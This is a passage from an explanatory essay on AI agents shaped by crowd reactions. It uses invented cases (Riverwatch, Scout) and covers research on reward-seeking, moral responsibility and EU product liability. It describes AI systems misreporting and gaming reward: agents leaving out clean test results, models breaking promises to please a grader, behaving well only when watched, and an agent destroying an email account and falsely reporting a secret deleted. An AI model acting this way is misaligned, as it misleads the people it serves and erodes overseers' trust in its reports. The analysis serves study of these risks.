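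Cancellation also doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose each of Riverwatch's followers misjudges a post by about one point in a random direction, and all of them overrate alarming posts by 0.05 points. With 100 followers, the random part of the average is typically about 0.1 points, twice the shared error, so the training signal is mostly noise. With 40,000 followers, the random part shrinks to 0.005 points, a tenth of the shared error. The larger crowd therefore gives the agent a much clearer signal that alarming posts get higher ratings. Followers who can see one another's likes may also copy each other's mistakes, which would make even the random errors cancel more slowly.

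Some of the failures involve no error. The shopping agent's users knew what they wanted, and so did the students who preferred not to read about grants. Halpern and colleagues observe that pooling people's ratings treats disagreement as noise around a "common ground truth". That assumption is reasonable when people judge the same thing by the same standard. The engineers whose replies improved Alibaba's coding model mostly wanted working software and could check whether they had it, so more of their feedback would probably have improved the model further. But most of Riverwatch's followers can't test their own water.

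## Whether the agent acquires an aim or only a habit

An agent that writes alarming posts because such posts got likes may have learned only to write in that tone. The third premise requires a lasting aim, and three tests can distinguish such an aim from a habit.

An aim should show up in situations the crowd never reacted to, as when Riverwatch moved to air quality and looked for frightening readings there. But a habit can also spread to new situations. OpenAI's models mentioned goblins far outside the personality where the habit began, presumably without trying to achieve anything by it.

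An aim should also guide the agent's choice of means, which a habit is unlikely to do. If Riverwatch only has a habit of writing in a worried tone, it will describe whatever readings it gets that way. If it aims to cause alarm, it will also choose its material, checking the worst stations, leaving out clean tests, and looking for another kind of reading if the utilities stop publishing one.

Finally, an aim should persist when the feedback stops. The company could switch off likes, stop training and watch what Riverwatch does for three months. Persistence by itself is weak evidence of an aim, because a habit stored in the weights would persist too.

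### What an agent could take from a crowd

Even an agent that passes all three tests could have acquired any of several aims. Riverwatch's agent could aim to inform followers about their water, which is what they say they want, to alarm them, which is what their likes happen to reward, or simply to get likes. In the spring, all three aims lead to the same post about rising nitrate, so the likes can't be used to tell which aim the agent has. Later, the aims lead to different posts.

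| Situation | Aim of informing people | Aim of causing alarm | Aim of winning likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrate rises three weeks running | Reports the rise | Reports the rise | Reports the rise |
| A repeat test comes back clean | Publishes it | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
| Followers tire of alarm and like calm posts | Stays accurate | Stays alarming | Turns calm |
| A private briefing that nobody can like | Stays accurate | Stays alarming | Has nothing to guide it |

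Only the aim of causing alarm should be called inherited. Its content came from the followers' slight preference for worrying posts, and a crowd with other tastes would have produced a different aim. Training on any crowd could produce the aim of winning likes, which no follower had. An agent that aimed to inform people would share its followers' stated wish, but that aim would probably come from the company's instructions, since the company trained the agent on likes and not on what followers said they wanted.

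Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, draws a related distinction between reward hacking and reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model reasons about what would earn a high reward and then does it. A well-known game-playing program that spun a boat in circles was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward. A model that decides against rigging a test because a grader would probably catch it is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

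Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take similar motives seriously, and that their risks differ. For example, Riverwatch might aim to be the version that the company keeps, rather than to win likes. It would then have reason to please the company's engineers even when doing so earned it fewer likes.

### Behaviour that spreads without an aim

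Training can spread a behaviour that nobody rewarded. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this works with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait changes from one generation to the next. If a given output always has the same amount of the trait, the equation reduces to:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

ΔT is the change in the trait's average level after one training step, s is the amount of the trait in an output, and ω is the output's new probability divided by its old one. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to become more likely in training. The trait need not be what earns the reward.

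Suppose that 20% of Riverwatch's drafts leave out a clean repeat test. Followers can't see the omission, but they like these drafts more because the drafts sound more worrying, so a training step makes them 10% more likely. Their share rises from 20% to 22%, a covariance of 0.02. Ten steps with the same proportional effect would raise the share from 20% to 52%.

Soubki and colleagues tested the idea on a very small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint that another person had suggested a certain answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90% of the time. After 100 training steps, they gave the models 512 questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost all of these wrong hints.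 Copying a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so it was probably a useful shortcut for a model that was bad at arithmetic.

The agent could produce this result without having an aim. If a crowd-trained agent starts doing things the crowd never rewarded, a researcher would first have to rule out that this behavior was a side effect of learning something the crowd liked.

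Other experiments suggest that narrow training can change more than a few linked traits. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies in which models that learned one kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, began to give harmful advice, deceive people or sabotage safety research. One explanation is that the training brings out a harmful persona that shapes behaviour in many other areas.

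Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They trained two models with equal computing power and largely the same data, but replaced 5% of one model's usual training with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour. That model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and 14 of these improvements were statistically significant. On impossible coding tasks, it scored 0.400 for not cheating, compared with 0.136 for the other model.

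The effect seems to depend on the model. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with one of OpenAI's open models but got much weaker ones with other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. Training on a crowd's likes is less careful than training on OpenAI's data, which was designed to reward good behaviour. A broad persona also isn't necessarily an aim, since a model can be careless in every subject without trying to achieve anything.

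Copying a crowd's text seems to have a cruder effect. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion weights on about 232,000 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days. After the heaviest training, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common false beliefs, fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. An equal amount of text from Reddit lowered the score to 21.4%, so most of the drop does not seem specific to Moltbook's agents.

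The researchers also had another model score the answers for alignment on a 100-point scale. The score was 93 before training, and 91, 80 and 93 after light, medium and heavy training on Moltbook. The corresponding scores after training on Reddit were 93, 75 and 87. If the model had absorbed an aim from Moltbook's agents, heavier training would probably have strengthened it, but the scores show no sign of that. However, the training data included only what the agents wrote, not how others reacted, so the results can't show what effect a crowd's votes would have.

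### Whether the agent changes its means

Reactions may strengthen a habit instead of teaching an aim if one method nearly always works. In the experiments of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), language models played games in which a key usually worked but a hammer was sometimes the better choice. If the models had encountered enough successful switches to the hammer, training taught them to switch when the hammer was better, and closed 74% to 95% of the gap between their original rewards and the best possible ones. If such switches were rare, training made them rarer, cutting the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

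Riverwatch's alarming posts about water almost always got many likes. It would therefore have learned to write more such posts, but perhaps not to find another way of causing alarm when there were no more bad readings to report. An agent that had succeeded in several different ways would be more likely to learn what those ways had in common.

The best evidence that training can give a model an aim that guides its choice of means concerns graders rather than crowds. Graders are the automated processes that score a model's outputs in training. A model that aims for a high score from its grader behaves just like one that does what its developer intends, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed.

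Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

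| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it if it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late version had broken the promise about as often as in the 87% case. It became honest mainly after reading that honesty would be rewarded, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leaders wanted it to finish the task. The trend was similar for trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users and developers, while its choices between other authorities changed much less.

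The late version tended to keep or break a promise depending on which it expected the grader to reward. Its use of opposite means to the same end is good evidence that it aimed to win approval, but not that it inherited an aim from whoever gives that approval.

The result may not hold for models in general. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and note that a model could reason about graders when coding but rely on simpler rules for satisfying users in ordinary chat. The blogger vigji (2026) attempted a replication in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. Meinke, who worked on the original study, nonetheless thinks today's models fairly consistently become reward-seekers.

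### From graders to crowds

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives a reason to expect similar results from crowds. Its model of selection covers a training loop that keeps successful copies of an agent, a customer who gives the next job to the copy that did the last one, and a platform that cuts off a copy for breaking a rule. The model includes only how often each action earns a reward in each situation, not who gives the reward.

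But a predictable reward is easier to aim at. Coding tasks often contain clear signs of what the grader will check, whereas Riverwatch gets no advance signs of what 40,000 people will like. A less predictable reward probably favours habits that happen to work over reasoning about what the audience wants.

The variety of the training may also matter. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help to test such arguments. Both study rewards in training, not crowds. If the toy model's result also holds for crowds, a general assistant that millions of people rate on every subject is more likely to acquire the aim of winning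 approval than Riverwatch, which one audience trained on one kind of post. Riverwatch would be more likely to acquire a narrow habit.

An agent with that aim would behave well wherever it expected people to notice and approve, but it would lack that reason to behave well where nobody was looking. Someone could redirect it without voting, by convincing it that its followers' tastes had changed. Retraining it on better reactions might not help much. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a reward-seeker's bad behaviour may change only its beliefs about what earns a reward in that setting, and not its aim.

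### What remains when the feedback stops

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, studied agents that keep notes on past tasks and consult them later, as Riverwatch does. Seven models took notes on harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household, while their weights stayed fixed. The researchers then gave them harmful requests, and all seven carried out more of these than they had without the notes. On one set of web tasks, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

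The agents added nothing to their notes during these tests, so the effect persisted without new experience. In a second version, the agents kept adding notes as they worked, and none of the seven returned to its original level of safety. The notes explained how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them, because every task had been harmless. In a test with GPT-4o, consulting more notes at a time made unsafe behaviour more common.

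Zhao and colleagues tested whether the notes' content was the cause by replacing the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful web requests that three of the models carried out.

| | No notes | With notes | Filler of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

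The effect therefore carried over to new situations and lasted as long as the agents read their notes, but almost disappeared without the notes. The agents had learned from their own work, not from a crowd, and what they acquired looks more like a general readiness to act than an aim to do harm.

### Whether a changed instruction is enough

A sceptic could conclude that agents pick up only shallow patterns from crowds, and that changing an agent's instructions or clearing its memory will remove them. The results with filler text support this view, and so does Grok's recovery after xAI removed the instructions to mirror users. De Marzo's copies also fit it, since they followed a majority only while they could see it.

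All of these cases involve context, but changes to the weights can be harder to undo. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on beneficial behaviour in many areas, it became harder to steer with harmful prompts. After further training on unsafe medical answers, it also kept more of its good behaviour than a comparison model did. They have not yet isolated the cause, but if good tendencies can persist when instructions change, bad ones presumably can too.

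Changing an agent's behaviour with a new instruction does not prove that the old behaviour was shallow. An agent that aims at approval would obey the instruction for as long as it expected obedience to win approval. Even an aim that exists only in an agent's notes can do harm while the agent reads them.

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes a vocabulary that allows for something between an aim and a habit. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside a model that influences its actions, and particular contexts can activate it. Riverwatch might have a pattern that makes it look for a worse reading whenever it sees one higher than last week's. It would still do this after it moved to air quality and after the likes stopped. But if every station reported steadily falling pollution, nothing would activate the pattern, whereas an agent that aimed to cause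 alarm would try to frighten people in some other way.

Researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues to find out which of these a crowd produces. They could train one copy of Riverwatch on documents saying that its followers now love calm posts, and another on documents saying that they love alarming ones. If each copy then wrote the kind of posts its followers supposedly loved, it would be aiming at their approval. If both kept spreading alarm, the researchers could remove the worrying readings and see whether the copies looked for another way to spread it.

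## Who is morally responsible

Families stopped drinking safe water because of Riverwatch, and none of its 40,000 followers wanted that. The fourth premise is that it is unclear who is responsible for such a harm. The moral half of that premise is false if we can identify someone responsible without stretching ordinary ideas about responsibility much. In most versions of the Riverwatch story we can, and it is the company. But some philosophers have argued that nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does, and in some cases they may be right.

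An older worry is that too many people are responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, in an article about public officials. He rejected the quick solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole organisation. He argued that officials are each responsible for what they contributed, unless ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the point to software in 1996. She described four barriers to accountability: many hands, the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies her warning to machine learning. Riverwatch's company could use all four barriers as excuses by pointing to the agent's followers, calling the drift a quirk of training, blaming the agent, and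 disclaiming responsibility in its terms of use.

When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to divide responsibility among them, but they are still responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, give the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design had several faults. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out how responsible each one was. A responsibility gap is a deeper problem, because nobody would be responsible even if we knew everything that had happened.

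### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the rule that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the candle's maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

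A machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings to suit the building. Matthias adds that as the programmer's influence on the machine shrinks, the influence of its surroundings grows, and that these can include "a potentially great number of people", which comes close to describing crowd steering twelve years before Tay.

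For an agent like Riverwatch, the argument would run as follows.

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if that person had some control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. No single follower had that control or foresight.
3. The followers as a body are not the kind of thing that can be responsible.
4. The agent cannot answer for itself.
5. The company and the developer did not choose the agent's aim and could not have predicted it.
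6. Nobody else is left, so nobody is responsible.

### What one like contributes

Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiment Harmless Torturers. A thousand people each turn up the dial on an electric shock machine by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference one notch makes, but after a thousand notches he is in agony. Each torturer can say that the victim would have been in just as much pain without their turn of the dial. Riverwatch's followers could say the same about their likes.

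Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, replies that a small chance of triggering a large harm still counts. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 sold. Most purchases change nothing, but each shopper faces a 1 in 25 chance that total sales are an exact multiple of 25, in which case one fewer purchase would have spared 25 birds. The expected harm of a purchase is therefore one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered one bird for every sale.

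Suppose n people act and together gain a benefit g, but one of their acts triggers a harm B. The expected effect of each act is then (g − B)/n, which is negative whenever the harm is larger than the benefit.

To apply this to a like, suppose again that Riverwatch drifts towards alarm if alarming posts beat calm ones by more than 100 likes. Suppose also that the drift makes 400 families spend $50 each on bottled water they don't need, or $20,000 in total. One like for an alarming post tips the agent only if everyone else's likes give alarming posts a lead of exactly 100. How likely that is depends on what the follower knows.

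| What the follower knows about the others' lead | Chance that one like tips the agent | Expected harm of the like |
|---|---|---|
| Every lead from 1 to 200 is equally likely | 1 in 200 | $100 |
| It follows a bell curve around 170, with a standard deviation of 20 | About 1 in 23,000 | $0.87 |
| It is exactly 170 | None | $0 |

In the first row, a well-informed follower would have a strong reason not to press the button, since a like can't be worth anything near $100 to the person who gives it. The second row shows why some philosophers distrust this reasoning. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson 2018) argues against it, and according to the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Nefsky draws on Budolfson's arguments about buffers. Someone who knows that a supply chain has slack can be confident that they are far from any tipping point. Here,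 a buffer of about 70 likes cuts the expected harm by more than 99%. Riverwatch's followers can see how many likes earlier posts got, so they know something about the lead, but not where the threshold is.

Kagan accepts the result in the third row. If reliable informants tell a shopper that the day's total will be 67 chickens, buying one does no harm and a consequentialist has no objection to it. This is awkward when applied to Riverwatch, because the more one-sided the crowd is, the harder it is to criticise anyone in it. When the others' lead is 170, the families lose the same $20,000, but no follower who knows the lead has any reason to hold back.

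Training may not involve a threshold. A like could change the agent's next post by less than any reader would notice, just as turning a dial up one notch could increase a victim's pain by less than he can feel. Kagan argues that a harm can't consist entirely of unnoticeable steps. If the victim could never tell one setting from the next, he would have to give the same answer at every setting when asked whether he is in pain. But he answers "no" at the first setting and "yes" at the thousandth, so at least one notch must make a difference he can feel.

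Nefsky replied in 2011 that "pain" is too vague for this argument, because the victim might begin to answer differently at some notch without feeling any worse. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post that defends consequentialism, argues that either many contributions each do a very small harm or a few trigger a large one, and that the expected harm is about the same either way. This dispute matters less for Riverwatch than for torture, since a family either stops drinking its tap water or doesn't. If 40,000 likes lead 400 families to stop, each like has on average a 1 in 100 chance of making one family stop, and an expected harm of 50 cents.

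Parfit also proposed that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Nefsky asks what puts an act in the set. If a like made no difference, the person who gave it can deny that it was among the acts that did the harm. The philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that people share accountability for the results of a joint project when each means to play a part in it. The torturers may have such a project, but Riverwatch's followers don't, because each of them only wants to know about the water at home.

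In *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016), Nefsky tries to explain how a small contribution can help bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens. If she is right, a follower could have a reason to withhold a like even with a lead of 170 likes.

But people aren't to blame for an act just because they had a reason not to do it. A parent who likes a post about nitrate probably doesn't know that the company trains on likes, and can't see the clean tests that Riverwatch leaves out. So ordinary followers are not to blame, and their ignorance is a better excuse than how little each of them contributed. The same ignorance wouldn't excuse the water-filter sellers, because they meant to cause alarm.

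### The followers as a body

Even if no follower is responsible alone, the followers might be responsible together. In 1970, the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of people, with no organisation or shared plan, can be morally responsible. She imagined strangers in a subway car who watch one passenger attack another. They could easily stop the attack together, though none of them could safely do so alone. Held argued that such a group is responsible for doing nothing when any reasonable person could see what it should do. When the right action isn't obvious, the group may instead be responsible for failing to organise itself to decide what to do.

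Riverwatch's followers are in a much weaker position to act than the passengers, because they can't see the harm and most don't know there is anything to stop. Their position would change if a newspaper reported that Riverwatch was hiding clean tests and they went on liking its posts. It would then be fairly obvious what they should do, and scattered people can organise when they have a reason to, as DoorDash's drivers did. Still, unlike Held's strangers, who could talk to one another, 40,000 followers would need time and a place to do so.

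Christian List and Philip Pettit set a stricter standard in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They count a group as an agent in its own right only if it has beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them fairly consistently. Their work on the discursive dilemma shows that majority votes can't guarantee this consistency, so the group needs a way to notice and repair contradictions in its decisions. To be responsible, it must also face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes.

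Unlike a company with a board and a chain of command, which can meet these conditions, Riverwatch's followers meet none of them. They never faced a choice as a group, and nobody showed them the combined result of their likes. Their reactions were combined only in the training run, which the company controlled.

### The agent

The agent did the harm most directly, but blaming it achieves little. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that there is no point in holding something responsible if praise and blame can't affect it, and that today's machines lack the necessary capacity for sensation. They don't rule out that future machines could have it. The company can train Riverwatch on people's disapproval, but that corrects the agent's behavior without holding it responsible.

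*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can divide up as it finds useful, without first deciding whether a machine is conscious. Maritime law already lets a court arrest and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach. In the same way, a court might seize the funds of an agent that pays its own server costs and has outlived its owner. The seizure could help someone recover a loss, but it would not make the agent morally to blame. It is also unnecessary in Riverwatch's case, because Riverwatch's owner is easy to find.

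### The company and the developer

Lauwaert and Oimann argue that people are responsible for a harm if they helped to cause it, decided freely, and knew or should have known that this kind of harm could happen. They deny that responsibility requires control at the moment things go wrong. In their example, a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver couldn't steer at that moment but had chosen to drive, knowing what might happen.

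The company behind Riverwatch easily meets the first two conditions. It connected the likes to the training, and nobody forced it to. It also gained subscriptions from the result while the families suffered the harm. Most importantly, it could have stopped at any time. Unlike the driver, who made one decision before setting off, the company decided every week to train on another batch of likes, so any excuse it had in spring was weaker by autumn.

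Matthias's assumption that society can't do without learning machines also fails here. He argues that tasks such as traffic control and planetary exploration are too complex for fixed programs, but a news company can easily avoid training on likes. It could have paid water engineers to rate the posts, or left the model as it was.

The remaining question is how much the company had to foresee. It couldn't have known in spring that Riverwatch would leave out clean repeat tests, but responsibility can't require that much detail, since the epileptic driver doesn't know which cyclist will be on the road either. Knowing only that something might go wrong can't be enough, because then every operator would be responsible for everything. A reasonable middle position is that the company must have been able to foresee this kind of harm well enough to look for it. Editors have long known that frightening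 news attracts attention, so Riverwatch's company could have foreseen a drift towards alarm. Meta had much less reason to expect that training on hearts would teach its chatbot to say goodbye too often.

Microsoft and OpenAI both accepted some responsibility when they faced this question, and neither treated its lack of control over users as a complete excuse. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack for what Tay wrote, but in the same apology it took full responsibility for not having foreseen the possibility. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update although some testers felt that something was slightly off, and it later wrote that interpreting users' feedback correctly was ultimately its own responsibility. Companies have commercial reasons to apologise, so these statements don't settle the philosophical question. But each company described its fault as a failure of foresight or judgement, which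 is where Lauwaert and Oimann would look for it.

The developer of the underlying model is further from the harm than the company is. It doesn't know who Riverwatch's followers are or what they like, but it probably knows better than the company how easily approval changes the model's behavior. Even Matthias allows that a maker might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly disclosing its dangers. If the developer knew that training on likes tends to distort the model and didn't warn its customers, it shares the blame. The company and the developer could then argue about how to divide that blame, as could the people behind the ferry disaster, but this is a problem of many hands, not a responsibility gap.

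A company could also take every reasonable precaution and still end up with a harmful agent. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four possible responsibility gaps: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. A careful company might not be culpable, which would leave a culpability gap. But it would still be the only party able to explain to the families what had happened, and it would have a duty to prevent it from happening again.

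### Five candidates for one failure

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents fail in a live test. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven cases in which they succeeded. In the first, a researcher told an agent called Ash a made-up secret and later asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash belonged to someone else and had no tool for deleting single emails. When she kept pressing, Ash offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a nuclear solution, and she approved this twice. Ash lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone, although the data was still recoverable. Ash's owner knew nothing about it.

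Shapira and colleagues name five parties who might be at fault: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who hadn't set up access controls, the developers of the OpenClaw framework who gave the agent unrestricted access to its computer, and the company whose training made the model easy to pressure. They leave the question open because they think psychology, philosophy and law would answer it differently. They also say that agents can cause outcomes for which no single person "can reasonably claim responsibility".

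In a later version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues explain that the unrestricted access departed from OpenClaw's default settings. Their setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which is that the agents aren't meant for use by several people and that untrusted people shouldn't have direct access to the agents' channels. Outside a research project, OpenClaw's developers would therefore bear little of the blame, and whoever set up the agent would bear much of it. The person who approved the reset twice would share the blame.

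One person caused this failure, so it wasn't crowd steering. But Shapira and colleagues suggest a cause that would also matter with a crowd. The agents had no reliable way to tell whom they served, and tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. If 40,000 people had each nudged Ash slightly, nobody could have picked out a culprit among them, but the owner who had connected Ash to them could still have been identified.

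### Shared duties without blame

Ordinary followers may have duties even if they did nothing wrong. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young's "social connection model", developed most fully in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), holds that people whose ordinary actions help to sustain an unjust system share a responsibility to change it, which they can usually do only by acting together. Sweatshops were one of her main examples. Someone who buys a cheap shirt shares this responsibility, though they aren't guilty of mistreating the workers who made it. Young meant the model to supplement blame, not to replace it where someone has plainly done wrong.

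Young argues that how much a person should do depends on their power over the system, the privileges they get from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act with others. In the Riverwatch case, power and privilege both make the company responsible, since it can change the training and earns money from the system. The families have the strongest interest in a change. The followers have little power individually, but they already form an audience with a shared comment section, which they could use to ask the company what it trains on.

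In her foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum objected that Young lets people off too lightly. If someone has a duty to help change a system and does nothing for years, it is strange to say they are still not to blame. The objection seems right for followers who learn about the harm and carry on as before, but weaker for those who never had a realistic chance to find out.

Young's model may also suit the wider practice better than it suits the case of a single agent. One company's bad choice of training signal is an ordinary fault with an obvious remedy. But if most news agents learned from readers' attention, a company that stopped training its agent this way might lose readers to the others, and readers could hardly follow the news without helping to train an agent. No single company could fix the problem, so shared duties would matter more.

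### Who answers under which facts

Different facts make different candidates the strongest.

| Facts | Strongest candidate |
|---|---|
| The operator trained on people's reactions and could have foreseen this kind of harm | The operator |
| The operator noticed the drift and continued because it paid | The operator, with little excuse |
| The developer knew that the model bends easily to approval and gave no warning | The developer, together with an operator that should have checked |
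| Some contributors meant the harm, and it would not have happened without them | Those contributors, together with an operator that left the channel open to them |
| Followers learned of the harm, could easily have acted together, and did nothing | The operator first, and the followers for failing to act |
| Nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm, and the operator took reasonable care and stopped promptly | Nobody is to blame, but the operator owes an explanation and a remedy |

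Riverwatch belongs in the first row, and moves to the second if the company sees what is happening and continues. Only the last row has a real gap in responsibility, and that gap applies only to blame. Operators will find this gap harder to claim as more cases become public. In 2016, Microsoft could say with some plausibility that it had not imagined what would happen to Tay. An operator that connects an agent to a crowd in late 2026 would have to explain why it saw no reason to look for similar problems after Tay, GPT-4o and Meta's experiment with hearts.

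## Who is legally liable

Whether a company must pay for a harm depends on what kind of loss someone suffered, which rules cover it and what the injured person can prove. As a result, a company may have to pay despite taking every care, or owe nothing in law for a harm it deserves blame for.

In another invented case, an online shop in the EU launches an agent called Scout in January 2027, built on another company's model. Scout finds products for customers and buys them once the customer has agreed a budget. The shop retrains Scout every week on customers' ratings. Customers like bargains, and they usually rate a purchase within a day or two of delivery, when nearly everything still works. Over the year, Scout learns to favour very cheap goods from unknown sellers and to avoid mentioning their drawbacks.

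In November, Scout buys a customer called Nadia an electric scooter whose battery has no safety certificate. The battery catches fire while charging, burns her arm and destroys her sofa, a camera she uses only for work and the only copy of her family photographs. Scout had also talked her into spending €4,000 on "collectable" trainers that she now cannot resell.

### The Product Liability Directive

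The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Member states must write its rules into their own law, so Nadia would sue in a national court.

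The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. Its preamble adds that this includes software running in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The shop counts as Scout's manufacturer because it sells Scout under its own name. But the preamble also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so the shop could argue that Scout only gave Nadia information. That defence would fit Riverwatch, which publishes posts, better than Scout, which placed the order.

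A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Poor value doesn't make an agent defective, but a steady preference for uncertified batteries probably does. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This rejects, for legal purposes, the excuse Matthias gave the maker of his learning lift. The executive stuck on the 34th floor would still get no compensation for her missed meeting, because the Directive covers only certain kinds of damage.

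Scout did not favour risky goods in January. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. The European Union removed this defence for defects due to software that the manufacturer still controls, and control lasts for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The law's preamble mentions machine-learning algorithms. Since the shop released a new version every week, it could hardly claim to have lost control. The result would probably be the same if Scout had picked up its preference from stored notes on well-rated purchases, because the shop could still have changed the software.

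The shop also cannot reduce what it owes by blaming the customers whose ratings trained Scout. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer still owes the injured person the full amount. This applies even when the third party means harm, as in the preamble's example of someone who exploits a security flaw. Nadia's compensation from the shop would therefore be the same whether the crowd steered Scout or scooter sellers misused it by rigging the ratings, although in the second case the shop might try to recover the money from the sellers under national law.

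A court could reduce Nadia's compensation if she was partly at fault, for instance because she kept charging a battery she knew was overheating. Her five-star ratings for earlier bargains also helped to train Scout, but it would be hard to argue that she was negligent in giving them.

The model's developer would also be liable if the model itself was defective, and Nadia could then claim the full amount from either company. However, the developer has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product, and the weekly training on ratings was the shop's idea.

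The shop's best remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect. This is judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whether or not the shop had it. Williams and colleagues had shown in 2024 that training on user feedback can produce harmful advice, and the shop could have found the problem by counting how many of Scout's purchases lacked a safety certificate. The shop can't rely on its terms of use either, because the Directive doesn't let a contract limit a company's liability towards an injured person.

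Nadia could therefore probably recover for the fire, but not for everything she lost.

| Nadia's loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Medical treatment and lost wages | Yes |
| Sofa | Yes |
| Family photographs | Yes, as private data |
| Camera used only for work | No, because it is professional property |
| Money spent on the trainers | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The families who bought bottled water because of Riverwatch would be in the same position as Nadia with her trainers. The Directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, but privacy violations and discrimination alone don't trigger liability under it. This is a serious limitation, because an agent that learns to flatter, alarm or sell will often cost people money or mislead them without injuring anyone. Nadia could still try a claim under contract law or other national rules.

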